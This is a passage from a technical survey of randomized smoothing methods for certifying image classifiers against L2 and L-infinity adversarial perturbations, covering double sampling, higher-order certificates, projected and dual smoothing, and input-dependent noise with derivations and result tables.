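Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5 and p1 is 0.877. The worst-case base classifier has one flat boundary, 0.58 from x. Another base classifier returns class A only in a slab centred on x, between two parallel flat boundaries, each 0.77 away. A noisy copy of x lands in the slab with probability 0.877, so p1 is the same, but the second classifier's vote changes only when the input has moved by 0.77.

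The gradient of A's vote share at x distinguishes the single boundary from the slab. A's share falls at a rate of 0.41 per unit of distance as x moves toward the single boundary. For the slab the rate is zero, because A loses votes at one boundary and gains as many at the other. A's share at a second noise level also distinguishes them, since at σ = 1 it is 72% for the single boundary and 56% for the slab.

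The contrast is much greater if f returns A inside a large ball. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet image has a length close to 194, and a ball of radius 194.4 around x again gives p1 = 0.877. Lowering σ to 0.49 puts practically every noisy copy inside the ball, and raising it to 0.51 puts practically every copy outside. With the single flat boundary, the same change in σ, from 0.49 to 0.51, would only lower A's share from 0.882 to 0.872. With the ball, the true L2 radius around x is about 12.6, over twenty times the black-box radius, because a perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the noise and barely lengthens it. The L-infinity radius is 8.3/255.

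A certificate that uses a second measurement depends on the lowest share that A could receive at x + v from any base classifier matching both measurements. Chernoff and Scheffé's 1952 generalization of the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives this minimum. Apart from sampling error, an extra measurement cannot reduce the radius, because it only removes classifiers from consideration.

### The votes for all classes

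Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) use the full probability distribution over classes instead of only the probability of the winning class. They also replace the set of permitted attacks with a simpler condition on f-divergences, a family of measures, including the KL divergence, of how much two distributions differ. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* describes their certificates as slightly better than earlier ones.

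Using the full distribution of votes does not avoid the impossibility theorems. With two classes, the distribution is p1 and 1 − p1, so it adds nothing to p1. With more classes and Gaussian noise, a classifier can divide the input space into parallel slabs, with the winning class at one end, the runner-up at the other and the remaining classes in between. The slabs can be chosen to match any set of vote shares, and the vote still changes at the radius R that Cohen and colleagues derived from p1 and p2.

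### Gradients and higher derivatives

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the derivatives of the vote share at x, which one can estimate from the same labels as p1. For Gaussian noise, the gradient of A's share is the average noise vector divided by σ², where vectors that did not produce A count as zero in the average.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the vote share of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier equals its Taylor series everywhere. The exact values of all its derivatives at one point x therefore determine the vote share at every other input. A certificate that used all these derivatives would give the true robust radius for every Lp norm, as long as the classifier abstains where no class has more than half of the votes. They conclude that the impossibility theorems cannot extend to such certificates.

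Using all the derivatives is impractical because an ImageNet image would require estimating 150,528 first derivatives and about 11 billion distinct second derivatives. Even the gradient is hard to estimate. With 100,000 noisy copies and p1 = 0.877, the error in the simple average is typically more than five times as long as the largest gradient any classifier with this p1 can have. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore designed more efficient estimators for the few quantities their first-order certificate needs, mainly the gradient's length and its angle to the perturbation.

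The gradient adds the most to the L2 radius when it is zero, since otherwise A's share already falls in some direction. The worst classifier with a zero gradient is the slab. Knowing that the gradient is zero raises the L2 radius from 0.25σ to 0.68σ at p1 = 0.6, from 1.16σ to 1.54σ at p1 = 0.877, and from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at p1 = 0.99. These values don't depend on the dimension d, and the certified region in this case is a ball, so its L-infinity radius still falls as 1/√d.

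Mohapatra and colleagues report large experimental gains for L1 attacks and for L2 attacks restricted to one colour channel, smaller gains for general L2 attacks, and some improvement for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. The L1 gains make sense because a change to a single value is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the certificate allows larger perturbations in such directions. They used 200,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet.

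### Many noise distributions

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* uses one noise distribution for voting and additional ones for measuring f. The smoothed classifier g still uses only the voting distribution, so its accuracy stays the same. The additional distributions affect only the certificate.

The paper proves that when the voting noise is uniform on a cube, a finite set of measuring distributions can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the best possible one. The proof divides the input space into a grid of small cubes and measures f with uniform noise on each. If f assigns class A to every copy from a cube, the whole cube belongs to A, apart from a set of zero volume. Counting only these cubes underestimates A's region, but the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. This method recovers f itself, whereas the derivatives recover only its Gaussian-smoothed version.

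The number of distributions grows exponentially with d. Dividing each axis into two parts gives about 10⁹²⁵ cubes for a CIFAR-10 image. Prior knowledge of f can reduce the number greatly. For example, if the boundary of A's region is known to be a cone with its tip at x, measuring with uniform noise in two balls of different sizes is enough to find its angle, but nobody has such knowledge about an image classifier.

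Computing the certificate is also difficult. With n uniform measuring distributions, there are up to 2ⁿ candidates for the worst-case region. Gaussian measuring noise reduces some of the integrals to two dimensions, but fitting the weights in the generalized lemma is still a hard optimization problem. The paper leaves a working implementation to future research.

Its experiment on CIFAR-10 tests whether the usual certificate can be improved. For uniform noise in a ball, that certificate can be the best possible one only if A's share falls as the ball gets larger. When the noise radius increased by 0.05, the estimated share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This is weak evidence unless the rises exceed the sampling error, because the estimate would rise about half the time even if the true share stayed the same.

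### Double sampling

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, use p1 together with q1, the probability that f returns the winning class under a second noise distribution. They prove that, with two classes, these two numbers are enough to certify the true robust radius if the second distribution covers exactly the region where f returns A. Finding that distribution would require knowing the region, so they use a simpler one.

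Their smoothing distribution is the noise with a spike at its centre that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Its density is proportional to

‖η‖₂^(−2k) × exp(−‖η‖₂² / (2s²)),

where η is the noise vector, k sets the strength of the spike, and s is chosen so that the average variance per coordinate is still σ². On ImageNet, the second distribution is the same noise restricted to vectors no longer than some length T. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that a second distribution with the same k but a lower σ worked better.

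For a perturbation v, the worst f that matches both p1 and q1 assigns points to A by the ratio of the noise densities around x and x + v, as in the usual certificate, but the cut-off for this ratio has one value within distance T of x and another farther out. A numerical search adjusts the two cut-offs until f reproduces p1 and q1, and certifies x + v if this f assigns more than half of the noise distribution around x + v to A. This takes 3 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with about 200 seconds for running the network on the noisy copies.

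Both probabilities are estimates, so each needs its own confidence interval with half the permitted failure probability. The certificate uses the least favourable pair of values in the two intervals.

### An L2 radius that grows with √d

The main theorem relies on what Li and colleagues call the concentration property. It requires f to return the right class at every point within distance T of x, apart from a set of zero volume. Here T is the radius that contains a fixed share of Gaussian noise, such as half, so it is close to σ√d. Under this assumption q1 is exactly 1. If k is less than d/2 by at most 15, and d is large enough, the certified L2 radius is at least

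0.02 × σ√d.

Dividing the L2 radius by √d gives an L-infinity radius of at least 0.02σ in any sufficiently high dimension. At σ = 0.5, this lower bound is 2.6/255. If T is set to contain half of the Gaussian noise, the explicit bounds in the proof hold in dimensions of about 40,000 and up, so they cover ImageNet but not CIFAR-10.

The proof uses only the fact that A fills the ball of radius T, and does not use p1. In high dimensions, a perturbation v is nearly perpendicular to the noise, so the squared length of η + v is close to ‖η‖₂² + ‖v‖₂². A keeps its majority as long as this sum is below T², or about σ²d, in more than half of the copies. The squared length of the spiked noise averages σ²d but varies widely and is usually below that average. For every permitted k, it is at most 0.98σ²d more than half of the time, so the sum stays below T² when ‖v‖₂² is small enough.

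The constant 0.02 has to hold for every permitted k. For k = d/2 − 4, which Li and colleagues use on ImageNet, the median squared length is 0.918σ²d. By the same reasoning, the L2 radius is about 0.29σ√d. At σ = 0.5, the L-infinity radius would be 36.5/255 in any high dimension.

Ordinary Gaussian noise cannot achieve this growth because its length hardly varies. Li and colleagues prove that if A fills only the ball, no certificate can give a radius proportional to √d for Gaussian noise, or for any fixed k, because the vote itself changes before the perturbation gets that large. In the earlier example with the ball of radius 194.4, the true L2 radius grows only as the fourth root of d.

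### Whether trained networks meet the assumption

Li and colleagues tested the concentration property on an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues had trained for σ = 0.5. Without noise, the network correctly classified 89 of 100 test images. For each of these 89, they drew 1,000 random perturbations at each length, starting at zero and increasing in steps of 10. For most images, the network was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it. Li and colleagues conclude that the property may hold for a significant share of images.

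The test used only random directions. If all 1,000 perturbations of a given length get the right label, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than 0.7% of such perturbations cause errors. The theorem requires that no perturbations cause errors, apart from a set of zero volume.

No useful classifier can meet this requirement for photographs of different classes at σ = 0.5. The following argument is not in the paper. The ball around each ImageNet photograph has a radius T of about 194, and no two images are more than 388 apart. The balls around a dog and a cat therefore overlap, and f would have to return both "dog" and "cat" on the overlap. At σ = 0.25, the same conflict arises for any two photographs of different classes that differ by less than about 0.5 in root mean square, which probably includes most pairs.

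The overlap is a tiny fraction of each ball, so random noise practically never lands there. Li and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small share of the ball is misclassified. If this share falls as exp(−d^a), for a between 0.1 and 0.5, the L2 radius grows roughly as d^(a/1.18). At a = 0.5, the misclassified share for an ImageNet image would have to be below 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

### Gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

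The table shows certified accuracy for networks that Li and colleagues trained with a penalty for giving different answers on different noisy copies of an image. Both methods use the spiked noise and 100,000 noisy copies per image. Double sampling divides these copies equally between its two distributions. Each value is the highest accuracy on 1,000 test images across noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The L-infinity radii are converted from L2 radii.

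| Test set | L2 radius | L-infinity radius | p1 only | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 50.9% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 32.3% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 9.2/255 | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 8.5% | 10.4% |

Across the three training methods tested, the average gains were 1.5 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 5 on ImageNet.

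With the networks in the table and σ = 1.0, the average L-infinity radius is 5.6 times as large on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet when the certificate uses p1 only, and 5.4 times as large with double sampling. This average would be about the same on both datasets if the L2 radius grew with √d in practice. Double sampling raised the average L2 radius on ImageNet by only 8%, from 0.80 to 0.86.

In another test, double sampling roughly doubled the radius for the Salman network, which had been trained on ordinary Gaussian noise but was smoothed with spiked noise. Li and colleagues explain that training on spiked noise makes networks more robust but weakens the concentration property, so double sampling increases the radius less. They acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training and the usual certificate still matches or slightly outperforms their method.

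Shu and colleagues later varied the exponent, originally 2, in the exponential part of the spiked noise. Their theory gives larger radii for smaller exponents when the concentration property holds. For real classifiers, which they say may not satisfy the property well, larger exponents gave better certified accuracy, with gains of up to 6.4 percentage points over the original double sampling on ImageNet. This mismatch between theory and practice is further evidence that trained networks do not satisfy the concentration property.

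### What a finite number of labels can prove

Li and colleagues found in simulations that sampling error quickly suppresses the growth of the radius with √d. The following argument, which is not in the papers, shows that this happens to every certificate based only on f's labels at a limited number of points.

Suppose the certificate examines n points, each within a root mean square distance s of x, and f returns A at all of them. f might return A everywhere, or it might have a flat boundary at Euclidean distance t from x, perpendicular to a randomly chosen corner direction of the L-infinity cube. By Hoeffding's inequality, any given point lies beyond this boundary with probability at most exp(−t²/(2s²)). For n = 100,000 and t = 5.7s, the probability that any of them does is below 1%.

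The certificate therefore almost always gets the same labels from both classifiers, and it can report only a radius that is valid for both. Under symmetric noise, the vote of the second classifier changes once the input moves a distance t toward the corner. That is an L-infinity distance of

5.7 × s / √d.

For an ImageNet image with s = 0.5, this is 1.9/255. This value doesn't depend on how many noise distributions the points come from or whether the certificate also estimates gradients. Reaching 8/255 with s = 0.5 would take about 10¹²⁸ labels.

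In double sampling, the second distribution has a maximum length T, so s is close to σ for copies drawn from it. A few copies from the first distribution lie about twice as far out, which raises the limit but does not change how it depends on d. The theorem's √d growth comes from assuming that q1 is exactly 1, which no finite number of labels can establish.

### Limits on how fast the network's output changes

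A certificate can also use information from the weights of f. Delattre and colleagues combine smoothing with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the network's output can change per unit of Euclidean distance. Their smoothed classifier averages the network's class probabilities instead of counting labels, because a label jumps at a boundary and so has no finite L.

In the usual worst case, the probability of A drops from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary. A limit on L rules this out, because the probability must then decline over a distance of at least 1/L. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, which Delattre and colleagues use as an illustration, this distance is about twice σ. By calculation, replacing the sudden drop with a steady decline over that distance raises the radius at p1 = 0.8 by about 18%. At σ = 0.5 the gain is only about 1%, because the noise already blurs the boundary over a greater distance.

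A valid certificate needs a proven upper limit on L. The simplest limit is the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. Delattre and colleagues compare this product with the steepest change they could find near test images by gradient ascent, both for ResNet-110 and for LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Noise level in training | Steepest change found | Product over layers |
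|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Training on noise makes both networks much smoother, which may help explain why smoothed classifiers often resist attacks beyond their certified radius. But a search can miss a steeper change elsewhere, so the values it finds are not upper limits. The product is a valid upper limit, but for ResNet-110 it is so large that the gain disappears. For LiResNet trained at a noise level of 0.5, the product is 6, which would raise the radius by about 8% at σ = 0.12 and p1 = 0.8.

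Delattre and colleagues use the estimated values in their CIFAR-10 experiment with LiResNet. The resulting accuracy is closer than the usual certified accuracy to the accuracy under attack, but they describe it as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not a guarantee.

The L-infinity radius would shrink even if L were known exactly. A classifier whose output declines steadily toward a corner of the cube can satisfy the same limit in any dimension. With σ and L fixed, its vote changes at the same Euclidean distance for every image size, so its L-infinity radius falls as 1/√d.

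## Fewer dimensions, or noise that depends on the input

The certified L-infinity radius shrinks as the number of input values d grows, so one response is to reduce d. Blum and colleagues suggest compressing images with principal components or an autoencoder before smoothing. This reduces the number of values that receive noise, but the attacker still controls every pixel of the original image. Kumar and colleagues recommend noise that depends on the input, but they give the idea one sentence in their conclusion and don't propose a method.

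### Noise in a subspace

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) represent each image by its coordinates along the first k principal components of the training images. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The method adds Gaussian noise to the k coordinates, rebuilds an image from them and classifies it.

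The formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives an L2 radius R in the k-dimensional space. Any perturbation v of the original image has a retained part, which lies along the k components, and a discarded part, which the projection removes before classification. The prediction cannot change if the retained part has a Euclidean length of at most R, however long the discarded part is. The certified region is therefore a cylinder, a k-dimensional ball extended without limit in the other d − k directions.

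Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) had already used the same construction in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*. They show that adding noise to the k coordinates gives the same smoothed classifier as adding it to all d values and then projecting. Projected smoothing is thus ordinary smoothing of a base classifier f that does not depend on the discarded directions. The certified region is larger only because the certificate uses this fact, which rules out worst-case classifiers that do depend on those directions. The day-or-night rule is still possible if the retained components can represent overall brightness.

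An autoencoder compresses images with a neural network, so certifying the original image also requires proving a bound L on the factor by which the network can stretch distances. A radius R for the compressed image then guarantees only R/L for the original. A projection never stretches distances, so the original keeps the full radius R.

### The L-infinity radius after projection

Let M be the largest Euclidean length that the retained part of a perturbation can have when no pixel value changes by more than 1. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the L-infinity radius is at least R/M. This bound cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because the Gaussian certificate is exact in the k-dimensional space.

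M always lies between √k and √d. It is at least √k because the squared length of the retained part, averaged over all corners of the cube, is exactly k. Keeping k of the pixel values and dropping the rest gives M = √k. If the retained directions include an even brightening of the whole image, M is √d, and projection does not increase the L-infinity radius for a given R. Principal components of photographs come close to this case, because photographs differ so much in overall brightness that a projection has to retain it to reconstruct them well.

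Awasthi and colleagues searched for subspaces that reconstruct images well and have a small M. For CIFAR-10, they kept 200 components per colour channel and proved that M is at most 30.2, compared with √d = 55.4. For a given R, this multiplies the L-infinity radius by 1.8.

However, that radius limits changes to the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, not changes to pixels. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 changes the average-brightness coefficient by about 1.0 in each channel, but with R = 0.5 the certificate allows a change of only 0.017 per coefficient. Awasthi and colleagues argue that people can see large changes to single coefficients, which is a reason to study this kind of attack, but the factor of 1.8 does not apply to the usual limit on each pixel.

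### What a certified volume leaves out

Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods by the volume of the certified region. Since the cylinder is infinitely long, they count only the part inside the cube of possible images, which has a volume of 1. The volume of this part is too hard to compute exactly, so they prove a lower bound using Vaaler's 1979 theorem that any slice through the centre of a unit cube, in any number of dimensions, has a volume of at least 1.

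The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits with images of the same size. They retained 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. Volumes are medians over correctly classified images, written as powers of ten.

| Method | Certified region | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Volume, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, SVHN | Volume, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | Cylinder | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 91.4% | 10^−1578 |
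| Ordinary smoothing | L2 ball | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 92.6% | 10^−4280 |
| Noise fitted to each image | Ellipsoid | 87.4% | 10^−3881 | 91.2% | 10^−4031 |
| Method of Yang and colleagues | L-infinity cube | 85.4% | 10^−6102 | 92.6% | 10^−6171 |

On CIFAR-10, projection increases the volume by 1,202 orders of magnitude and lowers accuracy by two percentage points. In 3,072 dimensions, enlarging a region by a factor of 2.5 in every direction increases its volume by about as much.

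We can convert these volumes into L-infinity radii. An L2 ball with a volume of 10^−4377 has a radius of 0.505, and the largest cube inside it has a half-width of 2.3/255. The L-infinity cube in the last row has a half-width of 1.3/255. So a difference of 1,725 orders of magnitude in volume corresponds to a factor of only 1.8 in the L-infinity radius.

Pfrommer and colleagues report that R for projected smoothing is very similar to the radius of ordinary smoothing, so the extra volume comes from the discarded directions. If R is also 0.505, the L-infinity radius is at most 0.505/√450, or 6.1/255, no matter which 450 directions the method keeps. If it keeps the principal components, the L-infinity radius is probably close to the original 2.3/255. The certified region has the same volume as a cube with a half-width of 11.8/255, but no cube of that size fits inside the region.

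The discarded directions do contain real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network with perturbations confined to directions that account for only 1% of the variance in CIFAR-10. These attacks could succeed as often as unrestricted ones, but they had to be roughly four times as large in L-infinity norm. In another test, they confined attacks to the discarded directions and limited them to 16/255 per value. The accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell to 71%, while that of projected smoothing stayed at 79%. Projection helped little when the attack could also have a part of length 1.0 in the retained directions, with accuracy at 35%, compared with 28% for ordinary smoothing.

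### Averaging a four-by-four image

A 4 by 4 grey image shows which attacks still have an effect after a projection. The classifier replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average, leaving four numbers. An attacker may raise or lower each of the 16 pixel values by e, which gives 65,536 combinations of signs.

If the attacker raises every value by e, each block average also rises by e, so the perturbation keeps its full size. If the signs alternate like the squares of a chessboard, each block contains two increases and two decreases, and all four averages stay the same. Of the 65,536 sign combinations, 16 keep their full size because all four values in each block move together, 1,296 cancel completely, and the rest shrink. A random perturbation will usually shrink, but an attacker can choose one of the 16.

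To check this against the formula for M, we have to rescale the block averages. The projection's coordinates are twice these averages, so noise of level σ on the pixels gives noise of level σ on the coordinates. Raising every pixel by e moves each of the four coordinates by 2e, a Euclidean distance of 4e. So M is 4, which is √16, even though the projection has reduced 16 dimensions to four.

Keeping one pixel from each block and dropping the other three gives M = 2, which doubles the L-infinity radius at the same noise level. But it also loses the benefit of averaging. If the pixels in each block were nearly equal, averaging would have let the classifier tolerate twice the noise, so the two effects cancel and both methods give the same L-infinity radius.

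### Two half-images

Xia and colleagues drop pixels in this way but use the dropped ones in a second image. Their method, dual randomized smoothing, splits each 2 by 2 block of pixels so that one half-image gets the top-left and bottom-right pixels and the other gets the remaining two. Each half-image has d/2 values, independent noise and its own base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds the two vote shares for each class and returns the class with the largest total.

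Suppose there are two classes, and the winning class has probabilities pa and pb in the two halves. An attacker who moves the halves by Euclidean distances a and b can lower these probabilities to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pa) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(pb) − b/σ). The vote is tied when the two add up to 1, which happens when

a + b = σ × (Φ⁻¹(pa) + Φ⁻¹(pb)).

The length of the whole perturbation is √(a² + b²). For a given sum a + b, this length is smallest when a and b are equal, which gives the certified L2 radius

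R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(pa) + Φ⁻¹(pb)).

If both probabilities equal p, R is √2 × σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is 41% more than ordinary smoothing certifies at the same σ and p. The L-infinity radius is R/√d, or σ × Φ⁻¹(p)/√(d/2), the same as ordinary smoothing gives for an image with d/2 values. The gain is a constant factor, so the L-infinity radius still falls as 1/√d.

Xia and colleagues split the input into two parts with m and n values and use the L2 bound of Wu and colleagues to derive a cap that falls as 1/√m + 1/√n. When m and n both equal d/2, this is 2.8/√d, which is the same rate as without the split but with a larger constant, not the better rate they claim. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, neither cap falls with d, and the cap is about 7.1σ with the split and 5σ without it.

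The table gives measured L2 radii, averaged over correctly classified images, for networks trained on noisy images. The L-infinity radii are converted from these. A σ of 0.18 is 0.25/√2, so at that noise level the dual method certifies the same radius for a given p as ordinary smoothing does at σ = 0.25.

| Test set | Smoothing | σ | Accuracy | Average L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
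| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.25 | 76.2% | 0.43 | 2.0/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual | 0.18 | 83.4% | 0.50 | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual | 0.25 | 78.1% | 0.56 | 2.6/255 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.25 | 67.0% | 0.48 | 0.32/255 |
| ImageNet | Dual | 0.18 | 70.6% | 0.51 | 0.34/255 |
| ImageNet | Dual | 0.25 | 67.6% | 0.62 | 0.41/255 |

At σ = 0.25, the dual method raises the average radius by about 30% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without lowering accuracy. Part of the gain may come from using two networks, each with 100,000 noisy copies of the input. The L-infinity radius on ImageNet is still about a sixth of the CIFAR-10 value.

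Xia and colleagues report their largest gains when they combine their method with a diffusion model. At an L2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rises by 10.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on ImageNet. To get these results, however, they rejoin the two noisy halves before removing the noise, so a perturbation of one half can also affect the vote on the other. The proof does not allow for this. They argue that an attack designed for the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, but this is an assumption. A valid radius for this set-up is smaller than the reported one by a factor of √2, because the whole perturbation then counts against both votes.

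### Splitting into more parts

The same reasoning, taken beyond the paper, applies to more than two parts. Suppose we split an image into parts of m values each, and the winning class has probability p in every part. An L-infinity attack of size e moves each part by a distance of at most e√m, so the certified L-infinity radius is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p) / √m.

The certified L-infinity radius does not depend on d. A 224 by 224 image can be divided into 49 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each taking one pixel from every 7 by 7 block. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is 2.7/255, seven times what ordinary smoothing certifies at the same noise level. The theorems for ordinary smoothing do not apply because a classifier that receives only one part at a time cannot combine weak evidence from the whole image.

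In exchange, every classifier has to recognise the object in a noisy 32 by 32 picture. Averaging the blocks and raising σ to match leaves the classifier with the same task and gives the same radius.

### Whether varying the noise can help

The recommendation of Kumar and colleagues is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, even though the theorem covers noise that differs between inputs. The caps that Kumar and colleagues prove assume the same noise distribution at every input, so they do not apply to input-dependent noise. The theorem of Yang and colleagues limits only a radius that holds at every input, and only for nearly tied votes, so it does not rule out a larger radius that holds only at photographs.

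A short extension of the brightness argument, which is not in either paper, closes most of this gap. Suppose the noise can have a different shape at every input but is always continuous and symmetric about that input. Let σ² be its average variance per coordinate at x. Each corner direction of the cube assigns a sign to every coordinate. If the noise's coordinates are summed with those signs, the variance of the sum, averaged over all corners, is dσ², so it is at most dσ² for at least one corner.

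Let f be a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to this corner direction, placed so that the winning class has probability p1 at x. When the input reaches the boundary, the noise there is symmetric too, so at least half of the noisy copies can land on the other side, whatever the noise level at the new point. The distance to the boundary depends only on the noise at x. Chebyshev's inequality limits this distance, and with two classes the L-infinity radius is at most

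σ / √(2(1 − p1)d).

This is the upper bound Kumar and colleagues proved for independent noise, except that it holds separately at each input and for every p1 above one half. For Gaussian noise with a different σ at each input, the same argument gives exactly σ × Φ⁻¹(p1)/√d, where σ is the value at x. Varying σ can therefore match the noise to what each photograph tolerates, but it cannot increase the radius for a given σ and p1.

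This argument applies only to noise centred on the input. It does not cover, for example, a scheme that first replaces the image with a similar one from a fixed list. Only the theorem of Yang and colleagues and similar arguments about distinguishability apply to such schemes.

### How fast the noise level can change

There are still good reasons to vary σ. An image near a decision boundary needs low noise to be classified correctly, while one far from any boundary can tolerate high noise, which raises the cap set by sampling. Several methods choose the best σ for each test image and then apply the usual formula. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that the resulting certificates are invalid. The formula assumes that an attacked image would receive the same noise as the original, but these methods would choose a new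 σ for it. The ellipsoids in the table of volumes have this flaw, but Pfrommer and colleagues included them deliberately as an overestimate of what such methods could achieve.

A small change in σ matters because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in high dimensions. If the boundary of f is a sphere around an ImageNet image, lowering σ by 1% can reverse the vote on that same image.

Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the noise level is σ0 at x and a smaller σ1 at another input, no certificate based on p1 can cover the second input when

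ln(σ1²/σ0²) + 1 − σ1²/σ0² < 2 × ln(1 − p1)/d.

A similar condition applies when σ1 is larger. The table gives the smallest ratio σ1/σ0 that the theorem permits. Súkeník and colleagues calculated the ImageNet values for 256 by 256 pixel images.

| Test set | p1 = 0.9 | p1 = 0.99 | p1 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p1 = 0.999, ordinary smoothing certifies an L2 radius of 1.5. When the noise depends on the input, certifying even a radius of 1 requires every input within that distance to have a σ of at least 0.477. The actual minimum is higher, because the table includes only the effect of the change in noise, not the effect of the perturbation itself.

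Súkeník and colleagues also provide a valid certificate. They require that the logarithm of σ change by at most r per unit of Euclidean distance. At each distance from x, they then need to check only the highest and lowest noise levels that this rule permits. In their experiments, σ depends on the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images. With r = 0.01, two inputs at distance 1 can differ in σ by at most about 1%.

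On CIFAR-10, this method improved certified accuracy over a constant σ at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but was generally worse at 0.5. Its main benefit was that certified accuracy dropped less abruptly at the largest radii. Accuracy without a required radius hardly changed, at 85.2% compared with 85.1% for a base level of 0.12, and 78.0% compared with 79.2% for 0.25. Numerical problems prevented the method's use on ImageNet, and the paper concludes that varying σ has limited potential to improve on a constant one.

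The restriction gets tighter if σ must grow with √d, as a fixed L-infinity radius requires. Súkeník and colleagues find that the relative difference in σ between two typical test images must then shrink as 1/√d. Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet takes an L2 radius of 12.2. By calculation, under the rule with a fixed r, two photographs with a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 could then differ in σ by at most about 8%, even with 100,000 unanimous votes.

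A designer can avoid this limit by dividing the input space into regions, each with a constant σ, as Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021. The noise level can then change abruptly between regions, but a certificate cannot extend past the edge of its region. Inside the region, the L-infinity radius is the same as for ordinary smoothing with that σ.
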